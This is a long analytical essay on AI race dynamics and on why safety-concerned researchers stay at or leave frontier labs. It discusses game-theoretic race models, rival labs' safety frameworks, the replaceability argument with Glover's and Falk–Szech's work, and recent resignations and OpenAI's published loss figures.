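Both players bear the expected loss from a catastrophe, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with coming second. A player therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I divided by p, whatever the size of D. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch its missiles can avoid the war, so the worse the war would be, the more reluctant it is to launch, but a player that holds back from deploying AI still suffers if its rival's AI goes wrong. This creates what Tan calls a "suicide region", a range of values in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it, because they would expect to lose more by coming second.

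He then lets a player believe that its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. The gain from going first becomes

own p × V − I + D × (own p − rival's p)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the safety gap from the two-lab example multiplied by the size of the disaster. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out, and a larger disaster now gives the player more reason to deploy.

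Suppose that I is 10 and D is 50, in any units, and that both players have a 90 per cent chance of alignment. Each will deploy once the system is worth about 11, although deploying only becomes worthwhile in itself at about 17. If one player thinks its rival's chance is only 80 per cent, its own threshold falls to about 5.6. If D also doubles to 100, the threshold falls to zero, and that player would deploy a system with no commercial value purely to stop the other from going first. So the people who fear catastrophe most and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to race.

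Tan acknowledges that the model has only two players, who face the same loss and learn about safety at the same rate, and that it takes their beliefs about each other as given. He expects the cancellation to survive with more players, and says that companion work lets the difference in safety arise from how much each player spends on it. He also assumes that the race has already begun, so a player who waits can expect its rival to go ahead. He cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players can still choose whether to race, and mutual restraint can last if the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

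The winner-takes-all assumption fits commercial labs poorly, since several of them sell competing models today. Tan shows that if the players shared the prize equally, the ordinary incentive to rush would disappear. But the saviour premium doesn't depend on how they share the prize, so profit-sharing would do little to restrain someone who races to prevent a disaster. His other remedy, which might do more, is to have each developer deposit a large sum before deployment and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification.

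Tan refers to the "Savior's Trap", but his algebra doesn't show that the saviour is mistaken. Going first does reduce the risk if the rival's system really is more dangerous and the rival really is about to deploy it.

### Would someone build it anyway?

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argues that technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for binding limits on AI, goes further. He told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026) that it was the labs' "fault that we have the race condition in the first place", because they never pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

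Lab staff can reply that their company is only one of several. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In such a world, one lab's withdrawal probably would not stop the others. This is a good reply, but it supports only the claim that AI will arrive if one lab stops alone. Karpf and Tegmark deny a broader claim, that AI will arrive whatever governments and companies do together. Altman made this broader claim in his 2015 email to Musk, when he doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. The narrow claim gives an employee a reason not to act alone, but she would need the broad one to conclude that a law or a treaty is pointless.

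Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the race itself doesn't prove the broad claim, because people may be racing even though it doesn't serve their interests. She compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In her main image, rival cities rush to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If she is right, the racers are making a mistake, and they may be able to talk each other out of it.

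Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with a payoff table in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). On the view they oppose, two powers that both hold back get 3 each, and two that both race get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. They reply that racing makes disasters more likely for the winner too, so the payoff of 4 is too high. If it is 2 instead, a power whose rival holds back does better by holding back as well.

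They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that such certainty is realistic and add that one side's choices affect whether the other side races. They are writing about nations, and recent evidence supports them there. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Among American labs, it is much safer to assume that rivals will race, because staff can see how much those rivals spend on it, but it is still not certain. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman agreed and Musk wrote "Dario is right", though the companies went on investing heavily, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In the two-lab example, leaving is the better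 choice if there is more than a one-in-twenty chance that B would stop.

### Does it matter who builds it first?

Two of the doctrines described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) disagree about whether it matters who builds superintelligence first. Believers in the dominance doctrine think that the first to build it will control it and use it to overpower everyone else, so the winner's identity matters more than almost anything. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect equally fast progress but think humanity is likely to lose control of such a system, in which case it hardly matters who built it.

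Many safety-minded lab employees hold a view in between. They fear losing control, as believers in extinction do, but think a careful developer has better odds. The strength of the "better us" argument depends on how much care helps. If nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people, realistic figures for A and B might be 19 and 20 per cent. With an even chance of winning, that safety gap would be worth half a point, and 4 points of race pressure would far outweigh it.

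In his second essay on pacing, Amodei rejects this picture of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether people can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Whether a developer loses control depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can inspect the model's internals, and whether it is willing or obliged to hold the model back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint has more force for loss of control than for misuse. A developer can plainly choose to block requests for help with weapons, but nobody has shown which training methods would keep control of a superhuman system. Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan for that yet.

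Some dangers depend less on who wins the race than on how hard everyone races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophic risk from AI. Who wins matters a great deal for one of them, misuse by whoever controls the system. But a careful lab that wins a frantic race has done little to prevent three others: a state starting a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, people handing more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, and a series of rapid disruptions wearing down institutions until they collapse. The fifth, takeover by a misaligned AI, depends on how much the developer's care can achieve.

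It also matters how long first place lasts. If B's riskier system arrives a few months after A's, A's victory protects nobody unless A uses those months to strengthen the world's defences or persuade B to change course. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI don't last, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. His evidence dates from 2025 and earlier, before AI systems did much AI research. Believers in dominance expect leads to last longer after that point, because a lab whose models improve themselves could pull further ahead every month, making even a small lead permanent. Abiri's evidence is too early to rule this out. If they are right, though, every lab has more to lose by coming second, so race pressure should rise.

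### Can staff tell that their lab is safer?

The safety gap is the most important number in the argument, and it is very hard to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines what a company would need to know before it could call a rival's safeguards weaker than its own. It would have to assess what the rival's model can do, often from the rival's own announcements, and find out which safeguards the rival uses. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and testing the finished model may not reveal them all. Safeguards that look different can also work equally well.

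Companies have trouble assessing the risk of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet established whether the model definitely needed them. Williams and colleagues write that companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their safeguards work. If an employee puts her lab's risk at 10 per cent and a rival's at 20, both figures are therefore guesses, and in the example an error of two points is enough to remove the case for staying. She may have good reason to think her lab is more careful, for example because it refused a risky contract that a rival accepted. But such evidence shows at most which lab is safer, and the argument depends on how large the difference is.

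### Does a careful leader make its rivals safer?

So far the example has assumed that A has no influence over B. Suppose A's example leads B to adopt better safeguards, so that B's risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent. With both labs racing, the risk is now 18 per cent instead of 19. If this effect is large enough, it can justify a lab's taking part in the race even when the lab has only a small chance of winning or adds a good deal of race pressure. Anthropic calls the effect the race to the top, and its main test case is the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023.

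There is evidence that rivals followed Anthropic's example. In announcing its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Governments took up the idea, and laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own success here, but the research centre GovAI broadly agrees. According to its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have followed with similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for regulation.

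The dates Williams and colleagues gathered strengthen Dubach's doubt about whether Anthropic caused this. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, when governments met in Paris for an AI summit, and Google DeepMind revised its own that month. This timing looks more like a shared deadline than gradual imitation.

Labs have also been slow to copy each other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, points out in *Don’t rely on a race to the top* that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. His main objection is that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every lab acts safely. A race to the top may improve the average lab while the most reckless one ignores it, and that lab may be the one that causes the disaster. He credits Anthropic with never claiming, as far as he knows, that the race to the top would be enough.

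Dubach proposes comparing how fast dangerous capabilities spread with how fast safety practices do, which is a better test than counting frameworks. Based on the evidence up to May 2026, he thought capabilities were spreading faster. The available figures are crude, but they fit his view. Meta took longer to publish a safety framework than Chinese developers took to close most of the performance gap with American ones.

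Labs can also copy each other's loopholes. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks have wording that refers, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such wording can let a company weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. Anthropic's original policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added a related provision in February 2025 and removed its broadest sentence that September. OpenAI added one in April 2025, on the conditions that it would announce any such change and stay more protective than the rival.

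Each clause sounds reasonable, since one lab's strictness does little good if an equally capable and less guarded model is already on sale. Williams and colleagues worry that when several companies have such clauses, one careless company could give the others permission to loosen their safeguards at once, or standards could slip in steps too small to notice. The clauses' publication dates don't prove that Anthropic's wording caused the later ones. But if the order of publication counts as evidence that Anthropic's safeguards spread, it also counts as evidence that its exception did.

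Frameworks matter only if companies keep to them when doing so is hard. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies have repeatedly altered or broken safety commitments that conflicted with releasing a model. Anthropic concedes that other parts of its plan failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. But its tests were too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed one, and governments moved slowly.

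The clearest case of copying came in September 2026. After Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should have the same access to a lab's systems as its employees, Altman promised that OpenAI would do it too. He was answering a specific proposal, so the cause is much less doubtful than with the frameworks. But this is still only a promise, and it came from one of several rivals. Overall, the evidence supports a modest influence on what other companies publish and a smaller, less certain influence on what they do. An employee who includes influence on rivals in the calculation has no good reason to give it much weight.

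### How much does a careful lab speed up the race?

A lab that trails the leaders may add little race pressure, because its rivals already have money, chips and reasons to hurry. This description fit Anthropic in 2022, when it trained Claude and held back from releasing it, but fits it poorly now. Karpf describes the company as winning the race, beating OpenAI "at its own game" while it prepares to sell shares to the public.

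Leading the race may add more pressure than following. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that anyone who wants to slow self-improving AI should ask the lab with the best model to let everyone else use it, but not to use it for frontier research itself. The other labs could then catch up without anyone advancing the frontier. Howard himself doesn't want to slow AI down. His point was that Anthropic was doing the opposite of what it should do given its own fears.

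If he is right, a lab can't assume race pressure will stay the same while it tries to extend its lead. In the two-lab example, raising A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent lowers the risk by one percentage point. If A's rival responds by hurrying, and this raises the risk by more than one point, the extra lead has made the world less safe, even if A is the safer lab.

This also puts two of the premises at odds. A race to the top requires rivals to watch the leader closely enough to copy its safety policies. Rivals who watch that closely will also notice when it releases a stronger model, and they have a commercial reason to answer with one of their own. It is hard to see how an employee could claim both that her company has a large influence on other labs and that it has little effect on their speed. Commercial rivalry has damaged safety in more established industries too. Homeland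 Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, leading to deaths.

Defenders of frontier work have an answer that applies even if the pressure is large. If safety research needs powerful models, as Anthropic argued in *Core views*, a slower frontier would slow that research too, and delay would gain little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, although they reject racing, note that such models may also do some of the research. This answer holds only if safety research keeps pace with capabilities as both speed up. Amodei used to rely on competition to make that happen, but by September 2026 he had concluded that capabilities must advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

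## "If I leave, someone less careful takes my place"

An employee can doubt that her company is more careful than its rivals and still find a reason to stay. She may expect the company to fill her post within weeks, so that her resignation would change little except who does the job. This is the *replaceability* argument, which holds that doing a job or an act makes little difference because someone else would do it instead.

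In the weak form of this argument, an employee's replacement would do the same work about as well, so leaving would achieve nothing and staying is acceptable because it does no harm. In the strong form, staying looks like a duty, because her replacement would be less worried about safety than she is, and the company would move as fast as before with one fewer person raising objections.

Neither form of the replaceability argument requires an employee's company to be better than its rivals. The argument for keeping a careful lab ahead gives staff at a careless lab good reason to leave. But on the strong form of replaceability, the more careless the managers are, the more they need someone inside who will object. Someone who accepts both arguments will stay at a careful lab to help it win and at a careless one to restrain it, so it is hard to think of anything she could learn about her employer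 that would persuade her to leave.

The strong form also depends on her being easy to replace as a worker, so that her departure wouldn't slow the project, and hard to replace as a critic, so that the company would lose something when she left. Some people are both, but the two conditions are in tension because managers tend to listen most to the people they most need to keep. An engineer they could replace in two weeks probably has little say.

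### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed this argument in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover noted that this would excuse nearly everyone, since somebody will always accept work as a hired killer or a torturer. He still thought the argument was very hard to refute for people who judge acts mainly by their consequences.

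Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejected the common reply "What if everyone did that?" The question sounds damning only when the act is described loosely. The scientist takes a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone did only that, the world would have the same weapons. Ignoring what other people will do can also end badly. Glover's example is a state that disarms because it would be good if every state did, and is annihilated because no other state followed. Lab staff who oppose a slowdown by their company alone reason as Glover does.

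Glover thought the side effects of taking or refusing the job gave a better answer. A person who turns it down can look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work by how useful it is. If she takes it, she makes the work a little more respectable among colleagues who value her judgment. Refusing on principle may make her whole profession slightly more uneasy about such work, while an applicant who fails to get the job just complains about the shortage of posts. If she refuses, she can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

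Glover gave particular weight to *spirals*, in which the number of people who act in some way affects how many others do the same. People sell a currency because others are selling it, and its fall persuades more people to sell. If refusals spread like this, the first person to refuse has a much larger effect than the loss of her own work. Glover admitted that it is often impossible to tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow. He also did not think that side effects always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job, but few frontier researchers lack other offers.

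Glover separated the argument "someone else will do it" from "my part is too small to matter", which lab staff can also make. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of any one bean, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a researcher who brings a dangerous system forward by an hour cannot count her share as nothing when thousands of colleagues are doing the same. The example does not settle the scientist's case, however, because a bean that one bandit leaves stays on the plate, whereas the scientist says that someone else will do the work if he refuses.

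### Advice on taking a lab job

Young people who worry about AI risk often face the scientist's choice when a lab offers them work. Many turn to 80,000 Hours' guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation substantially revised in August 2024. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that events since the first version had made them more concerned about such jobs. The organisation discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

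80,000 Hours' verdict on working at a frontier AI lab is "it's complicated", mainly because the jobs differ. It thinks some posts in safety research, information security and governance are among the best available for reducing AI risk, even at a company whose overall effect is harmful. Staff in those posts get stronger models, more computing power and closer contact with the people whose decisions they hope to change. But it expects the overwhelming majority of lab jobs, including those in sales and fundraising, to mainly speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to "feel awesome" about the company's success.

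80,000 Hours finds the replaceability argument "isn't that strong" as a defence of harmful work. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, so one more skilled person means more work done. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even if it would happen anyway. Glover would have resisted this last point, because he thought that people who refuse to take part in a wrong, whatever the outcome, may be protecting their own moral purity while others suffer the consequences. A researcher who cares mainly about outcomes will probably find the points about hiring more persuasive.

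The replaceability argument also applies to good work. If a colleague who trains larger models can say that someone else would have trained them, then someone else would also have done the safety researcher's experiments. Each person's effect is the difference between what they do and what their replacement would have done. Since skilled people are scarce, that difference may be large in both kinds of job, which strengthens the case for staying in a job that reduces risk and for leaving one that adds to it.

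An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defended doing capabilities work for a while in order to learn. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so the adviser argued that one more researcher adds only a 6,000th to the effort, while what she learns might make her far more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours would not rule out such reasoning but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical acts. The figure also looks too small for frontier labs, because most conference authors do not train leading models, and someone who joins the much smaller group who do adds a larger share.

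A safety-minded employee who stays for the sake of influence has to earn it. 80,000 Hours says staff can become part of a company's "conscience", but that this probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job, because in many cases objecting won't make a difference. It suggests spending almost all of one's working time doing the job well, since managers take criticism more seriously from a high performer. This advice creates little conflict for an alignment researcher, but someone who trains larger models earns the standing to object to dangerous work by doing that work well.

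A worried employee may also stop objecting over time. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues can change a newcomer's mind through social influence rather than good arguments. The organisation doubts that anyone's views would reverse completely, but it recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company. The strong form of the replaceability argument depends on the employee being more worried than her successor would be. If five years at a lab have made her just as relaxed, the company loses no caution when she leaves.

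*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic, even about safety jobs. Its author doubts that one extra researcher would improve the odds substantially, because no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people. The author adds that a researcher who makes an important discovery may have signed an agreement not to share it outside the company.

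### Who fills the empty post?

When a lab fills a vacancy by hiring from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy to fill. The chain ends only when a lab hires someone who would not otherwise have worked at the frontier, usually someone less experienced. An employee who leaves frontier work altogether therefore takes some ability out of the field, even if her lab replaces her within a week. This makes the weak form of the argument more accurate for people who change labs than for people who quit AI development.

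The claim that successors will be less careful is plausible but hard to check, because that would require comparing the views of people who leave with those of their replacements. If worried staff leave in large numbers and worried graduates stop applying, the remaining candidates will care less about safety. But a company may not replace its worried staff at all. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned over what they called a lack of support. OpenAI then dissolved the team, as 80,000 Hours recounts. Someone who favours staying can point out that OpenAI lost a safety team because of the resignations. The people who left could answer that they had little influence to give up, because OpenAI had reportedly never given them the computing power it had publicly promised.

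A successor can take over a resigning researcher's code, but that doesn't cancel the effect of her explanation for leaving on colleagues, recruits and lawmakers, or of what she does next. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours chose these cases to encourage others and does not count the people who left and had little effect. It gives as much credit to people who stayed, such as the OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities.

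Those employees used their influence, but others may be saving theirs for a more important moment. AI may soon weaken their bargaining power, so they should be able to say what would make them object.

### Mice, money and strangers

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that someone else would do the same. In an influential 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, participants could earn money by letting a mouse die. Those who bargained in a market were more willing to do so than those who decided alone. According to Boing Boing's *How markets allow people to violate their moral codes* (2013), Szech said that traders can share their guilt and see others breaking moral norms too. Falk said that in a large market people can tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will", according to a press release that Therapy Toronto reposted.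 For goods with no moral significance, the researchers found only small differences between deciding alone and trading.

The experiment is weak evidence about the excuse, because markets differ from private decisions in several ways. For instance, people who decided alone did so once, while traders had repeated chances to make a deal. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result, then ran more versions and concluded that the repeated chances, rather than the market, had weakened people's scruples.

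Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) isolated the excuse better in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They recruited 252 people, mostly students (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, an earlier version of the paper). In the first condition, 124 people each chose between taking €10 and letting a mouse die, or taking nothing and letting it live. The other 128 made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others would do. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if even one member took the money. Everyone who took the money got €10.

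A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups, even though a decisive refusal there would have saved eight mice instead of one. Refusing seemed pointless because it saved the mice only if the other seven members also refused. If each of them refuses with probability s, the chance of that is s to the power of 7, which is 48 per cent if s is 90 per cent but less than 1 per cent if s is 50 per cent. Participants who thought their own choice was less likely to matter were more likely to take the money.

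All the mice in the group condition died, so at least one member of each of the 16 groups took the money. In groups where two or more did, anyone who said that refusing alone would not have saved the mice was right. But if all eight members of a group had refused, they would have saved its eight mice.

People may claim that others would have done the same simply to excuse themselves. The researchers checked for this in a second experiment, where people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Outsiders with nothing at stake predicted the results, and their predictions closely matched the participants' beliefs. Lab staff could test their own belief in a similar way by asking recruiters, who have less reason to flatter them, how long a post like theirs takes to fill.

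The charity experiment again produced more selfish choices in groups. In one version, members chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that people who went first gave about as often as people deciding alone. Once anyone had kept the money, almost nobody after them gave, which is unsurprising because the first selfish choice had already destroyed the group's whole donation. A researcher who sees her colleagues accept a dangerous project is in a different position, because the project still needs her work.

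The experiments differ from lab work in other important ways. Participants who refused gave up €10, while a lab employee who leaves may give up millions in shares. The participants were mostly strangers, paid in sealed envelopes, so nobody could learn that someone else had refused and do the same, which ruled out Glover's spirals. One selfish person was enough to kill the mice, whereas a lab needs many skilled people to train a model.

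It was also clear which choice was selfish, because nobody could take the €10 for the sake of the mice. A few people in AI describe their own choice almost as plainly. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, repeats a story about a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50 per cent, and remarked that in the meantime he got "a nice house and car". Many lab employees, though, believe that staying is the altruistic choice, which gives them a moral reason to stay as well as a financial one.

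The mouse experiment therefore tested only the weak form of the argument, in which a substitute does exactly what you would have done. For the strong form, Falk and colleagues give an example from politics. In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told members of parliament who wanted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia that other Western countries would happily fill the gap with "nothing like the same compunctions". Falk and colleagues accept that such a claim can be a real justification, but suspect it is often an excuse. Their results cannot show which it is at a lab, but they give some reason to think that people who believe they can't change the outcome will feel freer to do what earns them money.

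### Would a shared norm weaken the excuse?

*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) examines when people rely on the "replacement excuse". In its experiments, participants could turn down a profitable but selfish deal, in some cases knowing that another person would then take it. The 2017 version of the paper reported that participants did not use the excuse where a social norm condemned the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, they were more likely to act selfishly if someone else stood ready to do so. In 2023, Bartling and Özdemir wrote more cautiously that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

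The caution seems right, because participants in the mouse experiment used the excuse even though most people think it is wrong to harm an animal for no good reason. Killing a mouse for €10 may break no clear norm in a society where laboratories routinely kill mice, or a norm may weaken the excuse without removing it.

AI researchers have no agreed norm about which work to refuse. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work that mainly speeds up development of the most powerful AI while nobody knows how to build it safely. But it allows exceptions and says experts still dispute many of the considerations behind its advice. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, this lack of a norm should make the excuse more common. Researchers across the labs could agree on something narrower, such as refusing to work on a training run that breaks their company's own safety policy. Coxon's appeal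 to his former colleagues not to accept that "it's happening anyway" was an attempt to start such a norm.

An experiment could test whether this would work. Researchers could describe a risky project to AI engineers, tell a random half of them that most of their profession thinks it wrong to join, and ask everyone whether they would take part if a competent substitute were available. They should also ask how many colleagues the engineers expect to refuse, because a norm could work either by making people ashamed to use the excuse or by reducing the number of substitutes, which would make the excuse less true.

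Substitutes would have to follow the norm too. If nine people in ten followed it, 57 per cent of groups of eight, like those in the mouse experiment, would still include someone who didn't, and one person is enough to kill the mice. Labs are more vulnerable to refusal because they need so many skilled people, and a norm that nine in ten of them followed could stop a project. But if only safety researchers followed it, the people who build the largest models could carry on.

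Engineers who think they are doing good by staying may not respond to the norm at all, because it condemns selfishness and they don't see staying as selfish. They would be more likely to respond to evidence about how quickly labs fill vacancies and how much safety staff have changed their companies from inside.

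## Distrust of rival labs, and how it protects the belief

The "better us" argument depends on how much safer an employee's own lab is than its rivals. She sees her colleagues every day, but she knows people at other labs mainly from news reports, public documents and colleagues who used to work there. This makes her more likely to misjudge the rivals, and she has a reason to judge them too harshly.

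In the two-lab example, A's staff thought that keeping their lab in the race lowered the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19 per cent. Suppose B improves its safeguards, and its risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent. The world is safer, but the risk is 18 per cent whether A races or closes, so A's staff have lost their reason for being in the race. If B's risk fell to 16 per cent, keeping A in the race would raise the risk of catastrophe by one point.

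An employee who cares only about the outcome should welcome B's improvement. But if she has also worked at A for years, made friends there and owns its shares, she may hope the improvement isn't real. She is then likely to engage in *motivated reasoning*, looking harder for faults in evidence she would rather not accept. She can do this honestly and without noticing.

She can keep distrusting B without denying any facts. Suppose she sees a 30 per cent chance that B is serious about safety, and B then publishes sensitive data to help the labs agree on a safety limit. If a serious lab would publish such data 60 per cent of the time and an unserious one 20 per cent of the time, she should raise her estimate to 56 per cent. If she decides that an unserious lab would publish it just as often, for the publicity, her estimate stays at 30 per cent. Nobody knows how often unserious labs publish sensitive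 data, so she can easily choose a figure that leaves her opinion of B unchanged.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

On 1 December 2026 Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, published *The paradox of competitive altruism*, an open letter to his former colleagues. Business Insider reported on it, and IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* summarises that report in Chinese. Zarkesh argued that Anthropic keeps pushing the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He feared that this gives the whole company an incentive to be pessimistic about its rivals' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI.

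While he worked at Anthropic, Zarkesh described its culture as a "hive mind". He did not realise then that its distrust might be turning some of its most important partners into enemies. He thought the race to the top had failed because Anthropic had not talked to its peers in enough depth, and that a company can't easily lead by example once it has alienated the people it hopes to influence. He wanted Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more, and he urged his former colleagues to meet people from other companies.

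Zarkesh included himself in the criticism. OpenAI had frightened him because it seemed to take some risks too lightly and to act rather carelessly. He also accepted that Anthropic had historical reasons to distrust it. But looking back, he thought he had been too prejudiced against Altman.

He also praised Anthropic's research, its efforts to recruit altruistic people, its work with politicians on regulation and the sacrifices it had made for safety, and he described Amodei as a leader who cares about his staff. This makes him a more believable witness than someone who only complained.

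Still, Zarkesh is one former employee, and having given up his job at Anthropic, he has a motive to believe that leaving was right, just as his former colleagues have a motive to believe in staying. He resigned partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better, and he became more convinced that he had been right to go after talking to hundreds of people in AI and the media. But the people who want to talk to someone who has recently left are probably not typical of the industry.

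Coxon, who resigned at about the same time, had done pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). His account supports Zarkesh's description of what their colleagues believe, but it doesn't show that they believe it because they need to.

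Coxon found a different fault at OpenAI, where he thought many people had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, OpenAI's staff may have less need to distrust their rivals, because people who worry less about catastrophe need less of an excuse for building AI. OpenAI's official position also depends less on being the only careful lab. In a November 2026 essay, Altman and Brockman said they wanted an industry in which many companies could succeed, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A researcher who had recently left Google DeepMind also spoke out the week Coxon resigned, but about the pace of development and the need for more openness, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety*. So the problem Zarkesh describes may be worse at Anthropic than elsewhere, because Anthropic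 has the most to lose if a rival turns out to be careful.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Zarkesh's main example was Anthropic's response to figures that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released on 22 November, nine days before Zarkesh's letter. They showed how the training loss of OpenAI's models had fallen since GPT-3.5. Labs usually treat such data as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

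In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how bad its predictions are on average. Perplexity expresses that loss as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. Lower is better for both.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki put the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was in effect choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens and the later model among 2.1. Pachocki wrote that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expected more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be.

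He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Labs would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone was finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Labs may not have long to agree on a first limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

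Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz thanked the company for sharing them anyway and collected similar reactions. Even Kokotajlo, who had more reason than most people to distrust OpenAI and had given up his equity so that he could criticise it, wrote, "Thank you for sharing this info. More than Anthropic did!"

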